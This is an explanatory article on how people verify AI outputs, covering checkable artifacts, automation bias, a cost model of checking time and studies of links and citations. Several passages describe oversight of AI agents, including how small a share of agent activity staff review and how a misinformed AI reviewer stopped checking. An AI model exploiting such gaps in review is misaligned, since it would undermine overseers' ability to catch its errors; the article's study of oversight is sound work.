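# Human verification of AI outputs: checkable artifacts and automation bias

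## What makes an AI output checkable?

In human verification of AI outputs, a person called the reviewer examines what an AI system has produced, such as a figure, a summary, a piece of code or a medical report, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the output. Organisations use review as a safeguard because AI systems still make mistakes, often in fluent and well-formatted work. How well review works depends on whether the reviewer can find those mistakes, and that depends a lot on the form of the output and on how readily people go along with a machine.

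### One revenue figure, two answers

Many companies run an internal data agent, an AI system that takes a business question in plain English, finds the relevant tables, queries them and replies. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, sketches one that is asked for Product A's net revenue last quarter. In the version he criticises, the agent replies with a single sentence giving the figure as $4.21 million. The figure may well be correct, but the person who asked can check it only by finding the data, deciding what counts as net revenue and writing a query, which is the work the agent is meant to save them.

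In Husain's improved version, the same figure comes with its evidence. The agent gives the definition it used (gross revenue minus returns minus discounts) and the company's official source for that definition. It shows the database query, which adds up the order lines for Product A in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2025 and returns $4,210,442. It breaks the total down by region: $1.74 million in the West, $1.16 million in the Central region, $0.89 million in the East and $0.42 million abroad. It links to the vetted report by a colleague from which it adapted the analysis, so the reader can compare the two. Finally, it lists what it could not verify. The returns table has no rows yet for that quarter, so the $0.7 million for returns is an estimate. Also, 183 of the 12,480 customers appear in the billing system but not in the customer database, so $61,540 has no confirmed customer.

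A reader can check most of this in a minute or two. The four regional figures add up to $4.21 million. The query shows that the agent took "last quarter" to mean a particular fiscal quarter, so a reader who meant a calendar quarter would spot the mismatch. The returns estimate is probably the most useful item. If returns are $0.9 million instead of $0.7 million, net revenue is about $4.01 million, and the reported $4.21 million is wrong in its second digit despite being given to three.

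A checkable artifact is anything delivered with or as the AI's output that lets a person test that output without producing the answer again and comparing. Artifacts are useful insofar as they reduce the time and effort a reviewer needs to find out whether the output is right. They rarely eliminate that work. For example, a reviewer may be able to check an answer about a company's orders against the company's records, but would still need to find out whether the company recorded all its orders.

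An explanation is not necessarily a checkable artifact. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent that rewrites the code for retrying a failed operation. If the agent supplies a paragraph on why the new waiting times prevent overload, the reviewer could find it sensible without learning whether the code works. If it instead supplies the maximum number of attempts, the list of errors that trigger a retry, and a test that moves a simulated clock through failure and recovery, the reviewer can check whether the retries ever stop.

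### How an artifact lowers the cost of checking

An artifact can show where a part of the output came from, split the work into small units, give the reviewer something trusted to compare against, or be something the reviewer can run. The revenue answer does all four. Husain's other two examples are narrower, so it is easier to see how each technique helps the reviewer.

One example is a tool that writes physical education lessons for schoolteachers. A teacher enters the grade, the length of the class, the location and the equipment, and gets a complete plan, all of which she has to judge. Husain's redesign starts from a plan that other teachers already use (at 14 schools, in his sketch) and marks only the edits. Its two edits shorten the warm-up to fit a 45-minute class and cut the main activity from four stations and eight balls to three stations and six balls, to match the teacher's equipment.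 She can accept or reject each edit separately, and she has reason to trust the original plan.

The sketch also shows what this approach can miss. The plan's equipment list includes three station markers, which the teacher never said she had. Neither marked edit touches that line, so a teacher who reviewed only the edits would not notice it. This is only a mock-up, and a spare cone would probably work as a marker.

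In the remaining example, which has higher stakes, a workers' compensation tool reads a patient's file, 18 records in the sketch, and writes a 52-page expert opinion for which a doctor is accountable. To trust it, the doctor has to check the facts against the file, which can take as long as writing the report. Husain advised the founder to have the tool present individual findings first, each with a link to its source page, and to assemble the report only from findings the doctor has reviewed. One finding is a contradiction between the treating physician, who recorded a leg-raise test as positive on page 31, and an earlier examiner, who recorded it as negative on page 22. Another is a lumbar strain from 2019, noted on the intake form. The finished report in the original design had stated that the claimant had no documented history of lumbar treatment before the accident. A strain is not treatment,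 but a doctor writing about what caused the injury would want to know about it.

All of this is design advice from Husain, who has spent three years helping companies evaluate AI products. He doesn't test any of it by measuring how many errors users found with the old and new designs, or how long they took. The essay is therefore good evidence of what a checkable output looks like, but it doesn't show that people check it.

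### The main kinds of artifact

In the table, an agent trace is the record of an AI agent's steps, actions and screenshots. A diff is a marked-up comparison of two versions of a document or program. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that mechanically checks that each step of a formal proof follows logically.

| Artifact | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance link, from a piece of AI-written text to the passage or data field it rests on | What the source contains, and whether it supports the text | Whether the source is right, or what the AI left out |
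| Laid-out steps, including agent traces | Where the work took a wrong turn | Whether the whole approach suited the question |
| Requirement checklist | Which demands of the task the AI addressed | Demands that never made it onto the list |
| Diff | What changed | Whether the unchanged parts still fit |
| Test | That the output behaves as expected in the cases tried | Behaviour in other cases, or whether the expectation was correct |
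| Formal proof | That the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement captures what people meant |

It is easy to forget the right-hand column when the artifact in the left-hand column looks reassuring. Jarmak accepts agent work on her own website only as diffs, but warns that being able to inspect a change is not evidence that the change is correct. She also warns that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests can repeat the program's mistaken assumptions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses an experiment to study how people respond to such limited evidence. Participants work with a coding agent on a feature that must pass a set of hidden checks before they hand it over. They have read in the instructions that the checks cover only basic functionality. The researchers can then see who treats the pass as sufficient and who goes on to inspect the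 code or try examples.

Checklists are less familiar than tests or diffs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements alongside the assumptions a computer-use agent made. Listing the assumptions is especially useful because a choice such as reading "last quarter" as a fiscal quarter may otherwise go unnoticed in the middle of a long trace.

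The right artifact depends on the task and the reader. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues against defaulting to tests and code diffs, which may mean little to the person who requested the work. Someone who requested a data pipeline might want a short file summarising its key steps, including how it treats missing values, while someone who requested a web page mostly needs to see the page. Husain notes that the coding agents Cursor and Devin already record short videos of the changes they make to a user interface.

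### The four outcomes of a review

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The invented numbers below are for a reviewer who looks at 200 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Output is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and the reviewer did this with the other 8. The reviewer also marked 9 of the 180 correct outputs (5%) as wrong. These false alarms are instances of underreliance, which is rejecting or overriding a correct output.

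An escaped error is an error that remains in the work after review. Each of the 8 wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted contains at least one. There can be more escaped errors than cases of overreliance, because a single output may contain several errors and a reviewer may spot an error but fix it badly.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this table. The reviewer judged 183 of 200 outputs correctly, or 91.5%. Someone who approved every output without reading it would score 90% and have a detection rate of zero.

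The effect of these rates also depends on how common errors are. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and only 10 are wrong, she catches 6. At a 5% false alarm rate, she also marks about 50 correct outputs as wrong, so roughly eight of every nine objections are mistaken. Jarmak describes the same problem for automated monitors, where a 1% false alarm rate produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million.

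Filling in the bottom row requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and in everyday work nobody does. One solution is to deliberately add known errors, called seeded errors, to the material and measure whether reviewers find them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. It leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

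Automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, while overreliance is a result that someone can count. A careful reviewer with no automation bias could still accept a wrong revenue figure because the fault lies in order data that no artifact exposes. Better evidence would help that reviewer, but not a colleague who sees a plausible number and never opens the query behind it.

This makes one piece of Husain's advice look risky. He suggests that once a user trusts the data agent to get a metric definition right, the interface can collapse that detail by default. That would make the screen cleaner, but it would also put the evidence one click further from the people who have become least inclined to look for it.

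### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI agents now produce work faster than people can read it. This is clearest in software, partly because software leaves good records. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) observes that code review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents have reversed that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing an AI's work. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to deal with the additional lines.

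Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that adopting successive generations of AI coding tools increased recorded code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, including review, though their data cannot show that review alone is responsible. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the results should be treated with some caution.

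In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from leading AI companies' own disclosures that staff review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read around 50 of them. These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour, and engineers may separately read the code that agents produce.

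*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive (G) with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them (H). While G stays at or below H, review can be substantive. Once G is far above H, approval continues only as a formality, and reviewers rely on proxy signals instead of understanding. For example, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes to check a change properly can handle 24 in an eight-hour day. If 60 arrive, each gets 8 minutes. A good artifact raises H. If it cuts the proper check to 10 minutes, the same reviewer can handle 48 changes a day, but 12 of the 60 would still go without a proper check.

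## How much checking is worth doing, and when does a better artifact help?

A reviewer may have 60 changes to approve but only enough time to check 24 of them properly. How carefully to check each one depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong, how much damage a missed error would do, and how quickly the reviewer can find an error. A better artifact can help with the last of these by making errors quicker to find.

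### Explaining an answer and verifying it

Experiments testing whether people rely on AI more sensibly when it explains its answers have mostly been disappointing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation helps someone make a decision only insofar as it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most, but an AI can reach a wrong answer by a route that looks sensible.

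Two of their examples use highlighted text. In one, an AI is asked where Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the relevant passage in a trusted source, and reading that passage is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, the AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive. The review opens by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so someone who looked only at highlighted praise could easily agree with the AI.

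Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, the person and the AI together always outperformed either one alone. They never did in the 21 tests where the explanation did not allow verification. The remaining three are ambiguous because the team also outperformed both members when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were published, which may have influenced the sorting. Outperforming both members is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help people let fewer errors through even if the team doesn't meet it.

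The clearest successes resemble problems where finding a solution can take an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick. For example, finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can prove that the maze has a way out, but not that it has none, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one crosses a wall.

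A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is closest. A legal path to its chosen exit no longer proves the answer correct, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help. That would work well if each exit had only one route, but with several routes the person would still have to trust that the AI had found the shortest.

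They also conjecture that an incomplete artifact, such as 90% of the path, could save enough effort to be useful. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gives this some support. It tested 264 people on a shortest-path task and 210 on a text-correction task. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance. However, the gaps were meant to make participants think, which is a different mechanism from making checking easier.

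People seem to value material they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI's advice was correct or whether they saw an explanation. But people can find evidence useful and still miss an error.

### Five experiments with mazes

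*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but is risky. They can also do the task themselves or check the AI's explanation. An explanation that takes about as much work to check as the task itself gives them little reason to stop accepting answers unchecked. In some earlier experiments, for example, reading the explanation took about as much work as reading the passage it explained.

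To test this, the researchers asked online workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers mainly measured overreliance, or how often people accepted these wrong suggestions.

| Study | What varied | Participants | Result |
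|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, and whether people saw the AI's path highlighted | 340 | Highlights reduced overreliance on hard mazes, but not on easy or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Overreliance was lower with highlights, on medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the highlights made an error, on hard mazes | 286 | Overreliance was 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
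| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, on hard mazes | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions |

Some people's data appear in more than one study, so the total is 731 participants. In Study 5, people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for explanations that used highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

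The written directions are probably the most instructive failure. They contained the same path as the highlights, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves, and they relied on the AI's wrong answers about as much as people who saw no explanation. So whether the same evidence helps can depend on how much work it takes to use. The medium mazes are also a reason for caution, because the highlights didn't help there even though the researchers had predicted they would.

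The 0% figure is tentative because it comes from an exploratory study in which only 15 people saw the blue path, each with about three wrong suggestions. Also, whatever turns the path blue must first detect where the AI went wrong. A mechanical check can do this for a rule as clear as "don't cross walls", but most mistakes in a medical report or a market analysis break no such rule.

Mazes are also an unusually favourable case. They have one right answer, which anyone can recognise, and the simulated AI always gave an accurate account of its path. The stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. Before the maze studies, the same researchers registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because there didn't appear to be a large effect. They think people could skim even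 the five-paragraph version, so the highlights saved little work. This explanation fits the theory, but they reached it after seeing the results.

Artifacts as convenient as a highlighted path are hard to find in practice. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand.

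### How long a reviewer should check

The maze studies show that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but they don't show how much checking is best. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) addresses this question with a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for something hidden.

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer takes k minutes to find it on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then:

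1 − exp(−V/k)

This curve has diminishing returns. If k is 5, a checker finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the remaining errors in the next five, for a total of 86%.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, often for someone else. Adding these costs to the checking time gives the expected total for each draft:

V + qc − q(c − R)(1 − exp(−V/k))

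The last term is the saving from checking. Each error found avoids the downstream cost c but adds the repair cost R, so it saves a net c − R.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the saving from one more is about q(c − R)/k × exp(−V/k). At the very start, when V is zero, this is simply q(c − R)/k. It is greater than 1 only if q is above a threshold:

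q* = k/(c − R)

If the AI's error rate is below q*, the reviewer should skip the check. If it is above, she should continue until the next minute saves exactly one minute. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = k ln(q/q*)

If k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, an escaped error takes ten hours to fix, and the threshold q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts are wrong, q is 11.8 times the threshold, so the reviewer should check for k ln 11.8, or about 12.3 minutes. She will still miss one error in 11.8, so about 0.85% of drafts will go out wrong.

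That is the same number as the threshold, which leads to Lijo's surprising result that a better AI can save checking time without reducing escaped errors. If only 5% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time falls to 8.9 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. Escaped errors fall only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

The reviewer's detection rate also falls as the AI improves, from about 92% when 10% of drafts are wrong to about 15% when 1% are. She is behaving sensibly throughout, so a low detection rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless.

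A better artifact can reduce both checking time and missed errors, because each minute of checking finds more. Suppose source links or a good test halve the time it takes to find an error, so k is 2.5. The best checking time falls to about 7.9 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with an error falls by half, to 0.42%.

### When the reviewer trusts the AI too much

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows the true error rate. In practice she has to estimate it, and an organisation can learn it only by auditing drafts. If she believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% actually are, she checks each one for only 0.8 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong, ten times as many as before.

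| Reviewer's belief, when 10% of drafts are wrong | k (minutes) | Checking time (minutes) | Wrong drafts that escape, per 1,000 | Expected total cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are wrong | 5 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 10% are wrong | 2.5 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 1% are wrong | 5 | 0.8 | 85 | 51.8 |
| 1% are wrong | 2.5 | 2.1 | 42 | 28.1 |

In the third row, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft than in the first, but she has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are included. Someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking loses k(m − 1 − ln m). Overestimating the rate does less harm, and a reviewer who does so tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

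The fourth row shows that a better artifact also helps an overtrusting reviewer. She checks for longer because checking now looks more worthwhile to her. But she still lets through five times as many wrong drafts as the well-informed reviewer with the worse artifact.

Another problem arises if the artifact makes her trust the AI more. In the model, the share of drafts that go out wrong is m × k/(c − R), as long as she checks at all. Suppose a neat set of links halves k but also persuades her that the AI is wrong half as often as it really is. The two effects cancel, so the same 0.85% of drafts go out wrong, though she checks for 6.2 minutes instead of 12.3 and feels more confident.

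This is also a reason to doubt the strongest version of Fok and Weld's claim. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that verifiability and usefulness are the same only when an explanation directly reveals the true answer. Less direct information, such as how accurate the AI generally is, can help people decide when to use their own knowledge. In Lijo's model, for example, telling the overtrusting reviewer the real error rate should raise her checking time from 0.8 minutes to 12.3, even though it doesn't verify any particular draft.

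### What the result depends on

The exact numbers depend on the exponential detection curve, which assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. This is unrealistic for errors she lacks the knowledge to recognise. When Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes, the logarithmic formula failed and the share of escaped errors changed as the AI improved. The conclusion about overtrust holds for any shape of curve. Believing that errors are rarer never gives a reviewer reason to check longer, so she is at least as fast and lets through at least as many errors.

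The model also assumes that each draft has at most one error, that every repair works, and that there are no false alarms. Real drafts can contain several errors, and finding one may make a reviewer suspicious enough to look for others, or satisfied enough to stop.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer counts all the time lost to an escaped error. A customer or another department often loses that time instead. Suppose she loses only 60 of the 600 minutes herself. Her own threshold becomes 5/50, or 10%, so when 10% of drafts are wrong she gains nothing by checking. She might therefore skip the check and let every wrong draft through, even if she knows the error rate.

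In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result. Some workers who act in their own interest, without any psychological bias, delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view. Small differences in ability can also lead to very different behaviour, because the worker's best choice switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything once delegating becomes slightly more attractive than doing the work by hand.

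These workers need checking to take less time or effort, or they need to bear more of the consequences of the errors they miss, as the bonus in the maze studies made participants do on a small scale. A warning about automation bias would not address either need.

### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, a Claude model, received short briefs, each with nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the figures in the companies' filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

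When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine figures. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked all nine. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught 32% of seeded errors and three caught 48%.

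The overtrust result was clearer. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, but in one condition told it that the rate was 3%. In that condition, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer was given the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of lost time later. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the error. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

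This is good evidence that a false error rate can disable an AI reviewer, which matters to companies that use one model to check another. It is weak evidence about people, who rarely see the costs written out and may not do the arithmetic when they do. Lijo also didn't vary how easy the briefs were to verify, so his work doesn't test the prediction most relevant to artifacts, that easier verification reduces both escaped errors and total time.

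### When checking is as hard as doing the work

A hard maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but its answer is clear once someone finds it. Other decisions are hard because several answers look plausible, and more effort may not show which is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asking 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as physician or surgeon. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights of the words that most influenced it.

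The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without AI. On easy biographies, the highlights reduced overreliance. The benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. This is compatible with the maze result, though it looks like the opposite, because the two kinds of highlight help in different ways. A highlighted path lets someone check an answer they couldn't easily have found. Highlighted words help mainly when the reader already has a good idea of the answer and can see that the AI relied on something irrelevant.

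Omissions are also difficult because, unlike a wrong figure, a missing fact leaves the reviewer nothing to look at. In Husain's example of the medical report, a link lets the doctor check each finding quickly. But to discover a relevant injury that the tool left out, she may have to read all 18 records, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

Suppose, in the search model, that an omission takes an hour on average to discover, and that the time to repair it and the time lost downstream if it is missed are the same as before. The threshold becomes 60/590, so looking for omissions is worthwhile only if more than about 10% of reports have one. A tool could omit something important from one report in twelve, and a sensible reviewer following the formula would never look. Better links for the findings already in the report would not make omissions faster to find, but a list of every record,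 marked to show which ones the tool had used, might.

Some questions have no demonstrably correct answer. Fok and Weld draw on older research about human groups, which distinguishes puzzles and mathematical problems from matters of judgement. A member who has the right answer to a puzzle can usually convince the rest by demonstrating it, but a group deciding a question of taste or policy can only try to agree. An AI's explanation can't demonstrate the answer to that kind of question either.

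Chance creates a similar problem. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper, yet one repays and the other defaults. If the AI makes the same prediction for both, it will be wrong about one of them, and checking beforehand could not have shown which. It can be unfair to count a reviewer's acceptance of the wrong prediction as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she relied on the AI when she had good reason to expect it to do better than she would.

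Many real tasks mix these types. If an AI recommends that a company buy one of two competitors, a reviewer can check the revenue figures behind the recommendation in a few minutes. It may take years to learn whether that competitor was the better purchase, and even then luck will have affected the outcome.

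## Do links to sources help readers find errors in AI-written text?

The page links in Husain's medical tool save the doctor from searching the patient's file, but she still has to decide whether each page supports the finding. How much she can rely on a link depends on how the AI system made it.

### Two ways of making a link

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that creates links as the model writes. It needs structured data, such as a table of basketball statistics in which every value has a named field. The language model writes a summary of the game but puts field names where the values should go, for example "visitor.city" instead of "Portland". An ordinary program then replaces each field name with the value from the table. When a reader moves the cursor over a number in the finished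 summary, a label shows which field it came from.

This guarantees that every linked number matches the field named in its link. If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined" instead of a plausible figure. But the model can still pick the wrong field. In one of the study's practice examples, a summary credits Stephen Curry with 38 points when he scored 37. The label shows that the 38 is his team's three-point shooting percentage.

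Such mistakes were rare. Three of the researchers checked summaries of 20 games and judged more than 99.5% of the links correct for both OpenAI models they tried. A simpler program, which searched finished text for values that also appeared in the table, got at most 46% right. An average game in the dataset has about 644 fields, so the same number often appears in several places.

The guarantee covers only the values that the program fills in. The model writes the words around them, so a summary could link both teams' scores correctly and still name the wrong winner. SymGen can also link a number to a calculation, such as the sum of the first two quarters. The program will add correctly, but the model chooses which numbers to add and could choose the wrong ones.

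Most documents are not tables. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) use GPT-4 to add links to ordinary prose after the summary is written. One prompt produces the summary, a second splits it into claims, and a third matches each claim to a passage in the source. Such a link guarantees much less, because it reflects the model's later judgement about which passage goes with a claim, and the model may not have relied on that passage when it wrote the claim.

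Doctors checked 159 of these links, from ten medical notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct and 12 wrong. In the other 18, the claim differed slightly in meaning from the source. For example, the model linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often, but not always, causes both.

Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations, claims that an AI makes without support in its source. A link from a hallucinated claim can still be useful if it leads to a passage that contradicts the claim. In one example, the AI wrote in a summary for a patient that her doctor had requested tests to monitor her blood pressure, but the linked passage lists her hypertension as stable. If the model finds no matching passage, the claim stays unhighlighted, which may also warn the reader. A wrong link is dangerous when the passage looks close enough to the claim to be convincing.

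### Do readers with links find more errors?

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and showed each of them four basketball summaries next to the full statistics. Only two of the summaries had SymGen links. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers created by replacing one number with another from the table that differed from it by at most two. Participants had to decide whether each summary was consistent with the table and earned a reward for each correct answer.

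Participants were equally likely to identify errors with and without links. With links, their average time to decide fell by about 20%, from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes, and they reported slightly more confidence (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44). Afterwards, 72% agreed that the links had made them more confident.

Lijo's search model offers one possible explanation. If links reduce both the checking time and the average time it takes to find an error by a fifth, the reader finds the same number of errors in less time. However, the study didn't measure why people stopped checking. It was also fairly small. The 60 participants judged at most 120 summaries with links, about half of them containing an error, so a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

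Kambhamettu and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They recruited 21 people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed results from the 20 who finished. Their median age was about 60. Participants read doctors' notes beside AI-written summaries and answered questions about the patient's care. Each question had five options, and participants had to select every correct one, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

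| Type of summary | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination relevant to the question | 12.5% | 70% |
| Verified by doctors beforehand | 75% | 90% (difference not statistically significant) |

Links also reduced the average time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes on the questions involving hallucinations, and from 2.5 to 1.4 minutes across all the questions.

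Each percentage in the table is based on only about 40 answers, because each person answered two questions of each type with links and two without. The top row therefore compares about 5 correct answers with 28. The difference is large, but the answers came from the same 20 people and covered only four summaries with hallucinations, so other notes might give quite different percentages.

Without links, participants got about 35 of the 40 hallucination questions wrong, but their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly from when they had links. An organisation would therefore have learned very little by asking these readers how well their checking was going.

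Links probably improved accuracy in the medical study but not the basketball study partly because the medical questions directed readers to a topic that the summary had got wrong, whereas the basketball participants had to look for an error anywhere in the text. The medical notes were also harder to search than a table of players' points. They were full of technical terms and abbreviations, so a patient without links might not have recognised the relevant passage even while looking at it.

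A reviewer of an AI-written report is usually in a position closer to that of the basketball participants, because nobody tells her which claim to doubt, so the 70% figure doesn't estimate the detection rate she could expect. To check everything, she would have to follow every link, which is slow even for experts. The doctors who validated summaries and links for the medical study typically took 10 to 25 minutes per pair of texts, although a typical summary was only 150 words long and its source 300.

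### How often people use the links

In both experiments, people knew they had to compare the text with its source. Chatbot users get no such instruction, and researchers who recorded what people did with references found that they seldom checked them.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

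The study was preliminary and had very few participants. Some students may have known enough to judge an answer without help; one of the questions, for example, was why leaves change colour in autumn. Still, they had been told to judge accuracy, so one might have expected them to check more than ordinary users would.

The mere presence of a reference may also reassure people. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups saw citations that the researchers had found by searching Google for the finished answer, while others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

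Citations increased trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. But when people checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). A check meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address, so this figure overstates how many sources they read. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced their trust or whether they checked because they were already suspicious. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it shows that irrelevant citations can raise trust but not how much overreliance they cause.

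When asked, people report more checking. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). In one open-ended question, they asked whether people checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, including 117 (13%) who said they always did.

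| Evidence | What counted as checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania, 12 students | Hovering over or clicking a reference | Rates below 25% on all nine chatbots |
| Ding and colleagues, 197 people who saw citations | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers, but 42% of people at least once |
| Kelley and colleagues, 890 people | Saying that they check, by any method | 75% of people at least sometimes |

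Much of the gap arises because the survey measures how many people ever check, while the 9.8% is the share of answers checked. In the citation experiment, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one, and those 83 checked an average of 2.3 of their ten answers. Someone who checks that often could truthfully tell a survey that she sometimes checks, even though she leaves most answers unchecked.

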